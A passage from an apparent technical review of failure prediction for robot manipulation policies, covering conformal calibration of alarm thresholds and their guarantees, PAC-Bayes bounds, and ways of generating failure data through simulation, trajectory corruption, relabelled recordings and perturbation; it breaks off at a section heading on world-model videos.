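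Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores pooled from every moment of normal work can cause false alarms in far more than 5% of rollouts, because each rollout gives the score many chances to cross the threshold. With a 5% chance at each of just 20 independent moments, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Neighbouring moments are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but the percentile alone doesn't show how much lower. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) set the threshold this way for a linear model that reads OpenVLA's internal activations. On simulated rollouts with undisturbed images, warnings were active for less than 3% of time steps, but a new warning started 3.32 times per rollout on average. Some of those warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA often fails even with undisturbed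 images.

### Ranking the peaks

Conformal prediction avoids this problem by using only the highest score from each rollout. The owner of the packing arm could use 38 of the 57 successes to fit the score and keep the other 19 for calibration. The two groups have to be separate because a model tends to give low scores to rollouts it was fitted on, which would make the threshold too low.

The owner runs the fitted score over the 19 calibration rollouts, notes the peak of each and sorts the peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak at position

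k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where n is the number of calibration rollouts, α is the false-alarm rate the owner will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 5% rate, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. For 10% it is the 18th, and for 20% the 16th.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the arm completes one more successful rollout under the same conditions, there are 20 peaks, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank. It exceeds the threshold only if it is the highest, which has a probability of 1/20. The argument requires the rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. The bound holds for any score, even random numbers, although random numbers would catch only about 5% of failures.

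### How many successes a target needs

Suppose the threshold is set from the peak failure scores of n successful calibration rollouts. A new successful rollout under the same conditions has a 1/(n + 1) chance of having the highest peak of all n + 1 rollouts, so the calibration set can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(n + 1).

| Calibration successes | Lowest rate they can guarantee | Packing time |
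|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 20 minutes |
| 19 | 5.0% | 38 minutes |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3 hours 18 minutes |

If the owner sets a lower target, k exceeds the number of rollouts, so there is no kth peak to use as the threshold. With 10 rollouts and a 9% target, for example, k = ⌈11 × 0.91⌉ = 11. Strictly, the threshold is then infinite and the alarm never sounds.

This affects the tests of FIPER, the predictor that combines action entropy with novelty. Römer and colleagues averaged its results over ten targets from 1% to 10%. For each real task they had only 10 calibration rollouts, enough for the 10% target but none of the others. In simulation they had 50, enough for every target except 1%. They also trained FIPER's novelty score on the calibration rollouts. They acknowledge that the proof requires separate data, but say that using the same rollouts for both worked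 well in their experiments.

Some methods also leave out the "+ 1" in the formula. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which predicts failures from a graph of the objects in the scene, omits it and treats its error level as approximate. The difference is usually small. With 50 rollouts and a 10% target, leaving out the "+ 1" sets the threshold at the 45th peak instead of the 46th, which raises the expected false-alarm rate from 9.8% to 11.8%.

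Ward and colleagues were concerned instead that the threshold depends on which rollouts are in the calibration set. They split their held-out successes in half at random 32 times, computed a threshold each time and averaged the results. Averaging should make the threshold steadier, but the ranking argument applies to each of the 32 thresholds, not to their average.

### Bands that follow the task

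A constant threshold has to be above the highest score that normal work produces. Suppose the packing arm's score is usually about 2 while it carries a part and 6 when it lets go, and the threshold is 7.5. If the part slips while the arm is carrying it and the score rises to 5, no alarm sounds, even though 5 is very unusual during carrying.

A time-varying band compares each score with what is normal at the same time in the rollout. Xu and colleagues build one for FAIL-Detect by dividing the calibration rollouts into two groups. One group gives the mean score μ(t) at each time t. For each rollout j in the other group, they find the largest deviation above that mean,

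Dⱼ = maxₜ [sⱼ(t) − μ(t)] / m(t),

and set the threshold at

η(t) = μ(t) + h × m(t),

where h is the conformal quantile of the Dⱼ. The function m(t) can be constant, which gives the band the same width throughout, or larger at times when normal scores vary more. If the packing arm's band is 1.5 wide, its threshold is 3.5 during carrying, and the slip raises an alarm. The ranking argument still works because each rollout in the second group again contributes a single number.

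The band requires more data because only the second group counts towards the guarantee. If the owner used 6 of the 19 rollouts for the mean, the lowest rate the other 13 could guarantee would be 7.1%. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5%, which takes at least 19 rollouts in the second group. They had hundreds for the flow-matching policies in simulation, but only 12 to 23 on hardware. Five of their eight hardware configurations had fewer than 19.

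Bands help most when a score drifts upwards. STAC, which adds up disagreements between successive plans, is an extreme case because its total can only grow. When Xu and colleagues replaced its constant threshold with a band, detection was faster in all eight simulated settings, and weighted accuracy improved in five. In the nut-on-peg task under normal conditions, where successful rollouts take about 151 steps, average detection moved from step 352 to step 119.

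For other scores the benefit is less clear. Huang and colleagues compared both kinds of threshold on their surgical tasks, with 19 calibration rollouts per task and a 5% target. They used expert demonstrations to set the shape of the band, so they could use the calibration rollouts to set its width.

| | Constant: catch rate | Constant: false-alarm rate | Band: catch rate | Band: false-alarm rate |
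|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-model score, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| World-model score, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 5.0% |
| logpZO, wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% | 65.3% | 1.2% |
| RND, wrist camera | 42.2% | 2.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 29.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

The band made logpZO slightly better on both measures and action-chunk entropy much worse on both. One possible reason is that uncertain moments come at different times in different rollouts, so the mean predicts them poorly.

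The main weakness of bands in general is their sensitivity to timing. Römer and colleagues point out that if a robot grasps an object only on its second attempt, every later step happens later than the band allows for. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a change of scene can also alter how fast the robot works.

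### What a 5% guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts that the owner might have recorded, but the owner has only one set. The true false-alarm rate is above 10% if all 19 calibration peaks fall below the score that 10% of successful rollouts exceed, because the threshold is then too low. This happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. By the same calculation, the true rate is above the 5% target for 38% of sets and above 15% for 5% of them.

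An owner who wants more certainty can record more successes. With 59 calibration rollouts and the threshold at the largest peak, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% in 95% of draws of the calibration set, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Recording 59 rollouts takes about two hours of successful packing. The threshold tends to be higher than with 19 rollouts, so the predictor may miss more failures.

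When a score separates successes and failures well, the choice of calibration rollouts has little effect on the catch rate. Huang and colleagues redivided their successful rollouts into calibration and test sets 500 times. The catch rate of their world-model score with the wrist camera averaged 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states in its analysis of STAC that the guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, and that it doesn't cover false alarms on successful rollouts in unfamiliar conditions. Covering either would require failure data or assumptions about what the unfamiliar conditions are like.

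Combining two scores can also change the false-alarm guarantee. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high, so its false-alarm rate can't exceed that of either score alone. If either score can raise the alarm, the two rates can add up, so two 5% thresholds guarantee only 10%. To guarantee 5%, the owner could calibrate each score at 2.5%, which takes 39 rollouts. Another option, which needs fewer rollouts, is to use the fitting data to put both scores on a common scale, then calibrate the larger of the two as a single score. Sentinel, which adds a vision-language model to STAC, has no guaranteed limit on its combined false-alarm rate, because *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* calibrates only the STAC part.

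### A guarantee for one particular dataset

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) object to guarantees that hold only on average. In a toy problem, they used conformal prediction to calibrate many predictors to a 5% error rate. The predictors met this target on average, but many individual ones did not. They instead use PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory, which gives a bound that holds with high probability for the dataset the engineer has.

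Their method learns a probability distribution over neural networks instead of a single network. Each weight has a mean and a variance, and the robot draws a network from the distribution when it needs one. The engineer trains a starting distribution P₀ on one set of environments and then adjusts it on a second set of N environments to get the final distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the second set,

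true error ≤ training error + √{[KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)] / 2N}.

The KL term measures how far the second round of training moved the distribution. A large move loosens the bound, because the distribution may have fitted quirks of those N environments. Farid and colleagues train the network to minimise the whole right-hand side of the bound. The bounded error counts misses and false alarms together, so rare failures have little influence on it. The researchers therefore derive a second version that bounds the two rates separately and lets the engineer choose how much weight to give each.

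They tested the method on a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so the warning has to come at least ten camera frames before a crash. Each of the two rounds of training used 10,000 simulated environments. With obstacles placed at random, the bound on wrong predictions was 12.8%, and the measured rate was 10.1% in simulation and 1 in 15 on real flights. When they hid extra obstacles behind others, the bound was 15.4%, and the measured rates were 12.5% and 2 in 15. The predictor missed no crashes in either set of real flights. In one test with a real arm grasping mugs, 4 of 30 predictions (13.3%) were wrong, slightly above the bound of 13.0%. That difference is well within chance, and the bound applies only to environments like the simulated ones.

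The packing arm has far too little data for PAC-Bayes. Even if the second round of training changed nothing, so that the KL term was zero, the square-root term at 95% confidence would add 2 percentage points to the error with 10,000 environments and 22 with 57 rollouts. The method also needs failures. The drone's predictor had thousands of crashes to learn from because the drone's policy crashed in about a quarter of the random environments. PAC-Bayes therefore suits robots with a good simulator. For false alarms alone, the 59-rollout rule gives the same kind of assurance with much less data.

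### Bounding missed failures

An engineer can also calibrate on failures, which bounds the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a driver warning system and a grasping robot. The method needs about 1/ε examples of unsafe situations to keep the miss rate below ε.

For the packing arm, the owner would find the peak score of each of the three failed rollouts, counting only scores early enough to be useful, and sound the alarm whenever a score reaches the lowest of these peaks. The peak of a fourth failure is equally likely to have any of the four ranks, and the predictor misses that failure only if its peak is the lowest. The lowest bound that three failures can support on the chance of a miss is therefore 25%. A 5% bound takes 19 failures, or about 380 rollouts and 13 hours of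 packing.

Even the 25% bound could cause many false alarms. In the earlier AUROC example, the lowest-scoring failure scored higher than only 33 of the 57 successes. A threshold at that failure's score would sound the alarm on the other 24, or 42% of the successes. Luo and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 1% in many of their experiments, but that depends on a score that separates safe from unsafe situations well.

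Conformal prediction can guarantee a 5% miss rate from 30 dangerous examples because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. If a fixed warning system catches all 30, its true miss rate could still be above 5%, since a system with a 5% miss rate catches 30 in a row 21% of the time. Luo and colleagues add that misses may be correlated. This matters little to a driver who meets one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but a company with a large fleet could see many warnings fail together.

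Failures used for calibration normally can't also help train the score, but Feldman and colleagues found a way to use them for both. A person watches the robot, in simulation if necessary, and stops it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The score of a new state is its distance to the nearest state at which the person stopped the robot, and the alarm sounds when that distance falls below a cut-off. Feldman and colleagues prove that, for this score, the same recorded unsafe states can also set the cut-off without losing the guarantee. They designed the method for datasets with as few as 25 unsafe rollouts, which can support a miss rate of 1/26, or 3.8%.

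Each score has only one threshold. If the owner sets it to limit false alarms, the miss rate depends on how well the score separates failures from successes. The same is true of the false alarm rate if the owner sets the threshold to limit misses.

### When the scene changes

The ranking argument fails if new rollouts differ systematically from the calibration rollouts. In simulation, the bands that Xu and colleagues calibrated under normal conditions still worked after the camera jumped. On real robots, such bands led to the many false alarms in changed scenes described earlier. Xu and colleagues note that successful rollouts in those scenes were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot that jerks near people, but a robot that folds a towel slowly has still completed its task.

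New bands based on successes from each changed scene generally worked better, but someone has to notice the change and record new rollouts. With the crumpled towel, the policy succeeded about 60% of the time, so collecting the 17 successes used for the new band would take about 28 rollouts. About 11 of those would be failures, so the engineer would no longer be limited to successes.

Ward and colleagues warn that changes less obvious than a crumpled towel can also invalidate the guarantee, including hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds deliberately altered rollouts to the training or calibration data to prepare for changes. This improved failure detection under changed conditions in simulation and on a real arm, but it doesn't restore the formal guarantee. Performance may still drop when a change is unlike the ones the engineers tried.

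### FIPER's three thresholds

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER with a constant conformal threshold, a conformal band, and a simpler threshold that they set separately at each time step. The step-by-step version ignores how many chances a rollout has to cross the threshold, so their proof of the false-alarm bound doesn't cover it. The constant and step-by-step thresholds are the cautious and sensitive ones from the earlier comparison of alarm rules. With FIPER's usual rule, the results were:

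| Threshold | False-alarm bound | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm, share of allowed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 0.73 | 45% |
| Band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 47% |
| Step by step | No | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 30% |

The step-by-step threshold scored best on the measure Römer and colleagues use to choose between methods, which rewards early alarms, so FIPER's main results use it. Its balanced accuracy only matches the band's. At the packing arm's 5% failure rate, switching to the band would raise the share of alarms that are real from one in eight to about one in five.

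Even the two thresholds with a bound had false-alarm rates of 13% and 16%, above their targets of 10% or lower. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the altered scenes in their tests, which the bound doesn't cover. They also suspect that it would help to use more rollouts, and separate ones for training and calibration.

They conclude that conformal thresholds are too cautious for predicting failures and better suited to detecting them. But they tested only false-alarm targets of up to 10%, while the step-by-step threshold, which raised alarms earlier, had a false-alarm rate of 35%. An owner who can tolerate that rate could set a conformal target of 20% or 30%, which would also lower the threshold and bring alarms forward. The owner would then know the expected false-alarm rate in advance, at least for familiar conditions.

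## Producing failures in simulation and by perturbation

Engineers who have too few examples of failure can deliberately cause more. In simulation, a robot arm can drop glasses repeatedly without any real damage, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded because the simulator tracks every object. It is harder to cause the failures that the real robot would have.

### Corrupting a successful trajectory

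The simplest method is to take a sequence of movements that works and spoil one of them. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, automated this with a program called FailGen. They applied it to RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks in which each demonstration is a series of keyframes, the poses that the arm reaches one after another. FailGen goes through the keyframes and tries seven kinds of error:

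| Failure | What FailGen changes |
|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | Leaves out the command to close the gripper |
| Slip | Opens the gripper shortly after it closes |
| Misalignment | Shifts a keyframe sideways, forwards or up |
| Wrong rotation | Turns a keyframe |
| Missing rotation | Stops the gripper from turning |
| Wrong order | Rearranges the keyframes |
| Wrong object | Applies the keyframes to a different object |

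A corrupted run can succeed, since a gripper 3 mm off-centre may still pick up the part. Duan and colleagues therefore use the simulator's success check to find settings that make the task fail.

A vision-language model was trained on 49,000 examples that FailGen produced from 79 tasks. It decides whether each step of a task succeeded and, if not, explains why. The model receives images up to the end of the step, so it detects failures rather than predicting them. Its yes-or-no answers were right 70% of the time on ten new RLBench tasks and 100% of the time on four tasks in another simulator, ManiSkill, where FailGen also produced the failures. On RoboFail, a set of recordings from a real arm, they were right 64% of the time.

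GPT-4o, with five examples in its prompt, scored 61%, 97% and 57% on the same three tests. The model trained on corrupted trajectories therefore beat it by 7 percentage points on the real recordings. The trained model also did much worse on the new RLBench tasks than on ManiSkill, so the move to real images isn't the only reason its score dropped from 100% to 64%.

*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan et al., 2025) creates failures in the ManiSkill simulator, where a motion planner moves the arm through a series of poses. It shifts one pose by up to 0.1 (presumably metres), rotates it by up to 1 radian, or freezes the arm for a while. As one of two checks on its examples, it saves a run only if the task then fails. The failure can come several steps after the change, for instance when a poor grasp lets the object slip on the way to its destination.

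The second check tests whether the arm can still recover. The researchers pick a pose from the failed path and a nearby pose from the correct one. They then replay the task, sending the arm to the failed pose, on to the correct pose and through the remaining steps. The example enters the dataset only if the task now succeeds. This is useful for a failure predictor because it shows that the failure was still avoidable at that point, so an alarm there would have come in time.

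The resulting dataset has 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections from three tasks with cubes, plus about 56,000 normal examples. But the types of failure are unevenly represented. In the task of picking up a cube, fewer than 200 of about 23,500 failures come from a wrong rotation, and none from a vertical shift. This is probably partly because only failed runs were kept, and a gripper can often lift a cube at a slightly wrong angle. A model trained on the dataset helped raise the success rates of three VLAs by up to 22.6% on average in ManiSkill. This is encouraging, but the improvement was measured in the same simulator that produced the failures.

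### Relabelling real recordings

Engineers can also create failures from real images without making a robot fail. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) starts from BridgeDataV2, a large collection of recordings of a real robot succeeding at tasks. The researchers considered editing the images but judged current image-editing models physically unreliable, so they changed the instructions instead. For example, if a recording shows the robot putting a spoon in a pot, changing the instruction to "put the spoon on the towel" turns it into an example of failure.

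A language model writes the new instruction, or a program swaps a preposition. To represent an attempt that made no progress, the researchers keep the instruction and replace the final image with the first one. They also create more successes by reversing recordings, so that opening a drawer becomes closing it.

These labels follow from how the researchers built each example, and no simulator checks them. A label can be wrong if the new instruction happens to fit the old images. For example, images of a spoon in a pot on the stove arguably also fit an instruction to put the spoon on the stove.

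Pacaud and colleagues combine these recordings with simulated failures from 52 RLBench tasks. In simulation, the gripper fails to close, misses the object, takes the wrong object or leaves the right one in the wrong place. They also write faulty plans, for example with two steps swapped or one missing. Their model, Guardian, can reject a bad plan before the arm moves. To judge execution, it compares images from before and after a step, so it can detect a failure only after the step has been carried out.

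They tested Guardian on three sets of real images. RoboFail is the set on which AHA scored 64%. RoboVQA shows a robot and people carrying out tasks. UR5-Fail comes from the researchers' own robot. The table gives accuracy, averaged over plans and execution where a test has both:

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure training | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated failures | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
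| Relabelled real recordings | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training on simulated failures alone made the model worse on RoboVQA and did not improve it on UR5-Fail. Adding relabelled recordings gave the best result on all three tests. The combined set is also larger, which may account for part of the gain, but training on 18,000 simulated examples without real images had helped little.

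The execution half of UR5-Fail is the most relevant test for a failure predictor, because a learned policy produced those failures on a real arm and people labelled them. On its 140 examples, Guardian and GPT-4o both scored 77%, although GPT-4o had no failure training. Guardian led GPT-4o by 6 percentage points on execution in each of the other two sets. An engineer should therefore try a current general-purpose model before building a failure dataset.

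Across four test sets, Guardian caught 76% of execution failures and raised false alarms on 9% of successful steps. It caught 96% of attempts that made no progress but only 61% of cases where the right object ended up in the wrong state or place. On the packing arm, it could therefore miss many parts that land in the wrong compartment. If a rollout has ten steps and false alarms are independent across steps, 61% of successful rollouts would have at least one false alarm.

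Guardian was still useful on a real robot that could replan and retry up to three times. In 60 normal trials, it raised successes from 34 to 44. In another 60, where a person moved or swapped objects, it raised them from 9 to 38. Without failure training, the same model lowered successes to 28 in the normal trials and raised them to only 25 in the disturbed ones, so the manufactured failures clearly helped here.

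### Rerunning the policy in a changed scene

A scripted error shows what happens when a gripper closes too late, but the packing arm's policy may never make that mistake. To get the policy's own failures, an engineer can change the scene or the instruction and run the policy again. These runs also provide the policy's internal activations, which predictors such as *SAFE* need as input.

*SAFECAST* produces failures by adding objects unrelated to the task and rewording the instruction, while keeping the policy fixed. Because the goal is unchanged, the original success check still applies, and each new rollout is labeled by its actual outcome.

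Many perturbed rollouts succeed. In the simulated sets for the VLA π0, 125 of 177 did, so labelling every perturbed rollout a failure would have been wrong 71% of the time. The perturbations still increased the share of failures, from 16 of 452 ordinary rollouts in the training data to 15 of 87 perturbed ones. These aren't exact failure rates, because the researchers set quotas for each outcome and rejected rollouts in which the gripper's path nearly repeated an earlier one.

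The success check has to change if the instruction changes the goal. In one experiment, the researchers told the robot to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, so a bowl on the plate now counted as a failure. π0's success rate fell from around 90% to around 50%, but training the failure predictor on these rollouts didn't improve it.

The main tests used new scenes in simulation and on a real arm, with clutter, new objects and different lighting. The F1 scores, which count both misses and false alarms, are averages over a range of thresholds:

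| | Alarm on every rollout | *SAFE* | *SAFECAST* |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Perturbed rollouts improved the predictor in every row. For π0 on the real arm, though, raising an alarm on every rollout would have given a higher F1 than either predictor. Constant alarms get a high F1 when most rollouts fail, so the predictor may still have been useful, but it was far from reliable.

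Predictors trained with extra objects and simple rewording generally did worse when the researchers also added changes in lighting, tabletop colour and grammar. One possible reason is that the number of training updates stayed the same, so the predictors trained less on each kind of change.

Simulation can also provide the training data while real rollouts are used to set the threshold. A predictor trained on simulated π0 rollouts and calibrated on perturbed real ones had an average F1 of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real rollouts.

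### A digital copy of the workspace

A standard simulated kitchen may have little in common with the place where a robot works. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) builds a copy of the actual workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. The policy then receives images much like those from its real camera.

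Ahmed and Begum ran a flow-matching policy in the copy about 500 times for each of two tasks, picking up a candy and putting it in a bowl. They moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees, added random noise and pushed actions towards the edge of the safe region. About 40% of the rollouts failed, giving around 200 failures per task from two hours of computing. The packing arm would need about 4,000 rollouts, or 133 hours, to produce as many.

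The outcome of a rollout doesn't say which steps were dangerous. To label the steps, Ahmed and Begum first give each one a safety score h. It depends on whether the camera can see the object, whether the image looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network learns from the rollout outcomes how much each of these matters at each stage. Then they work backwards from the end:

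yₜ = min(hₜ, 0.99 × yₜ₊₁),

where the final y is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The predictor learns to estimate y from the current observation and action, and a value below zero counts as a warning.

With this rule, every step of a failed rollout gets a negative label. A step 100 steps before the end gets −0.99¹⁰⁰, or −0.37, at best. Labeling early steps this way is reasonable if the object started somewhere the policy couldn't reach. But if random noise caused the failure near the end, the earlier steps were fine and their labels are wrong.

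When the predicted value drops below zero, TAIL-Safe adjusts the action until the value is positive again. On the real robot, this raised the success rate from 20–25% to 100% on both tasks, with 50 rollouts in each condition. The improvement is large, although the exact baseline is uncertain because 25% of 50 is not a whole number of rollouts.

The 100% figure doesn't measure how many alarms were false, because an unnecessary correction counts as harmless if the robot still succeeds. The paper also gives two figures for the warning time before a failure, 410 milliseconds in the main text and 23 milliseconds in the appendix. TAIL-Safe can use a short warning because it corrects the robot automatically, but a human operator couldn't react in either time.

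On simulated rollouts, disagreement among five policies reached an AUROC of only 0.53, because the policies tended to choose the same wrong action. TAIL-Safe reached 0.999, but so did the safety score h alone. Since h also helps produce the training labels, these near-perfect results probably overstate how well the predictor would perform against labels from an independent judge.

### Searching for conditions that are likely and harmful

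Random changes waste many rollouts on conditions that the policy handles easily. The packing arm's owner would learn more by searching for a common problem that is just bad enough to make the arm drop a part than by searching for the worst case, which might be somebody knocking over the whole table.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, draw conditions from a distribution that takes both likelihood and harm into account. Let φ describe the conditions, such as the position of a part or the lighting. The engineer supplies a prior p₀(φ), which says how likely each condition is, and a cost J(φ), which says how badly the rollout goes. A rollout counts as a failure when its cost reaches a threshold J*. In a slightly simplified form, the method samples conditions in proportion to

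p₀(φ) × exp(−max(0, J* − J(φ))).

If a condition causes a failure, the exponential is 1 and only its likelihood matters. If the rollout falls short of failure, the weight shrinks with the distance to the threshold. Suppose the packing arm has a threshold of 10 and four possible conditions:

| Condition | Prior probability | Cost | Weight | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | 0.900 | 4 | 0.002 | 3% |
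| Part lies off-centre | 0.060 | 11 | 0.060 | 77% |
| Glare on the part | 0.039 | 9 | 0.014 | 18% |
| Table knocked over | 0.001 | 50 | 0.001 | 1% |

A search for the highest cost would return the table every time. The sampler mostly returns off-centre parts, along with near misses caused by glare and an occasional accident with the table. A cost of 50 earns no more weight than a cost of 11, so one spectacular failure can't crowd out the others. (Dawson and colleagues use a smoother version of the formula, in which a very severe failure can get up to 2.7 times the weight of one at the threshold.)

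When there are many continuous conditions, they can't all be listed in a table, so the method starts with a set of conditions drawn from the prior and repeatedly makes small random changes to each. The basic version accepts every change that raises the weight, and accepts a change that lowers it with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. Accepting some changes that lower the weight lets the search leave one kind of failure and find another. A faster version also uses the gradient of the cost, if the simulator can provide one.

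The method also introduces the cost gradually, by multiplying the exponent by a number τ that rises from 0 towards 1. At first the samples follow the prior, so they spread through the plausible conditions before concentrating on failures. This makes them less likely to all end up at the first failure found.

Dawson and colleagues use the failures to repair policies, not to train failure predictors. They alternate between finding failures and adjusting the policy, because a repaired policy fails in new ways. On 1,000 randomly drawn conditions, their repaired policies generally failed less often than policies repaired with worst-case searches. This is indirect evidence that the sampled failures were more representative. To train a predictor, an engineer could keep the simulated rollouts and label them by whether they reached J*.

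The engineer's choices strongly affect the result. If gaps to the threshold are measured in millimetres instead of centimetres, their values are ten times as large, and the sampler gives almost no weight to near misses. If the prior omits a condition, the search never tests it.

### What the simulator leaves out

Dawson and colleagues also measured how often the same policy failed in simulation and in reality. A one-tenth-scale car had to overtake other vehicles using camera images. The original policy failed in 4.4% of 1,000 simulated trials but in 5 of 20 real ones. If the real failure rate were also 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 trials would happen about once in 700 tests, so the simulated rate was almost certainly too low. The repaired policy failed in 0.6% of simulated trials and 1 of 20 real ones, so the repair seems to have worked in reality too.

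Some failures have causes that a simulator doesn't model at all, such as the loose cables and lost data packets that Dawson and colleagues mention. Contact is a more common problem for robot arms. Ahmed and Begum's copy of the workspace reproduces how objects look and how the arm moves, but not the forces between them. It predicted success for 8% of the grasp failures they observed on the real robot. They tested only rigid objects. A simulator that treats a plastic clip as rigid can't produce a failure in which the clip bends and springs out of the packing arm's gripper.

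Replaying real failures in the simulator is a good way to look for such gaps. *Fail2Progress* (2025) describes a robot that does this when a skill's result differs from what its planner predicted. If the simulator reproduces the real result, the robot attributes the failure to the planner's prediction. Otherwise, it attributes the failure to a gap between simulation and reality. The owner of the packing arm could replay all three recorded failures this way with almost no effort.

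A simulator can match a real robot's overall failure rate but produce the wrong kinds of failure. For example, the simulated arm might miss grasps as often as the real one drops parts. *SC3-Eval* (2026), which evaluates policies in generated video, therefore also checks whether each generated rollout ends in the same category as its real counterpart: success, failure to follow the instruction, failure to lift the object, or failure to place it.

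The list of errors can be too narrow even when the simulator is accurate. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to its seven failure types, and suggest running learned policies in simulation to find others. According to Pacaud and colleagues, the original training data for *I-FailSense* (2025), a vision-language model with a separate failure classifier, focused on mismatches between instructions and actions. When they retrained the model on Guardian's broader set, its accuracy on execution in RoboFail rose from 43% to 76%. On failures from their own robot's policy, it rose only from 47% to 55%, so the broader set still left out much of what mattered for that policy.

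### Detectors that recognise the perturbation

Manufactured failures can contain clues that real ones lack. FailGen makes an object slip by opening the gripper soon after it closes. A detector trained on these slips may learn to detect them only right after the grasp, and so miss a part that falls at second 55 after the packing arm's gripper closes off-centre at second 40. Guardian's examples of no progress use the same image twice, so a detector can recognise them by checking whether the two images are identical. Two real photographs of a stalled robot would differ at least slightly, so the 96% catch rate for this kind of failure may overstate how many real cases the detector would catch.

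The choice of successful examples can make this worse. Lin and colleagues save a perturbed run only if it fails, and their successful examples contain no perturbation. A network trained on such data could learn that any deviation means failure and raise an alarm whenever the real arm takes a slightly unusual but harmless path.

*SAFECAST* and TAIL-Safe keep perturbed rollouts that succeed, so that the predictor doesn't learn to treat the perturbation itself as a sign of failure. If an extra mug appears in both successful and failed rollouts, its presence alone doesn't distinguish them. An engineer can test any predictor for this problem by comparing its failure scores on perturbed and ordinary successes. If the perturbed successes score much higher, the predictor is partly recognising the perturbation.

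### How the mix of failures changes predicted risk

Even realistic failures can give wrong probabilities if some kinds are too common in the training data. Correcting for the overall share of failures, as engineers do after resampling, doesn't solve this. If the base rate is b, the risk after seeing a warning sign x is

risk(x) = b f(x) / [b f(x) + (1 − b) g(x)], with f(x) = Σ mₖ fₖ(x),

where g(x) is how often the sign appears in successful rollouts, fₖ(x) is how often it appears in failures of kind k, and mₖ is the share of failures that are of that kind. Training on synthetic failures replaces the real shares with whatever shares the generator produced.

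Suppose the packing arm fails in two ways. Either it misses the grasp, or the part catches on the edge of the box. The gripper is off-centre in 60% of missed grasps, 5% of edge catches and 2% of successes. The part is tilted in 60% of edge catches, 5% of missed grasps and 2% of successes. The base rate of failure is 5%. Missed grasps make up 20% of real failures but 80% of failures in the synthetic data.

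| Warning sign | Risk learned from synthetic mix | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| Off-centre gripper | 56% | 30% |
| Tilted part | 30% | 56% |

At a 50% threshold, the predictor would raise an alarm for the less dangerous sign but not for the more dangerous one. The overall base rate is correct in both columns.

Pacaud and colleagues checked their mix of synthetic failures by running a policy on 92 RLBench tasks and labelling three failures from each. They found a broadly similar distribution. This is a sensible check, but the policy's failures also came from a simulator, and another policy could fail differently.

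If the real shares are known, the engineer can weight each kind of failure by its real share divided by its synthetic share. In the example, missed grasps would get a weight of 0.25 and failures at the edge of the box a weight of 4. But three real failures are too few to estimate the shares. A kind that makes up 20% of real failures has a 51% chance of not appearing among the three, and its estimated weight would then be zero.

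## Generating failure videos with world models

A world model, which predicts what the cameras will see after given actions, can produce training videos as well as risk scores. The owner of the packing arm would give it one real image and an altered version of the movements that followed, in which the gripper opens before it reaches the box. If the model has learned how parts behave, it generates a video of the part falling, even though no real part ever fell there.

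Such a model samples future images from

p(o₁, …, o_H | o₀, a₀, …, a_{H−1}),

where o₀ is the real starting image, the a's are the movements and H is the number of steps. The engineer keeps o₀ and replaces some of the a's.

When a world model generates a failure, nothing breaks, and nobody has to reset the scene or enter the friction and stiffness of every part into a simulator. The images also look like those from the real camera. But unlike a simulator, a world model outputs only images, so somebody has to work out from the video what happened. The video may also show something that could never happen.

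### Dream2Fix: altering successful movements

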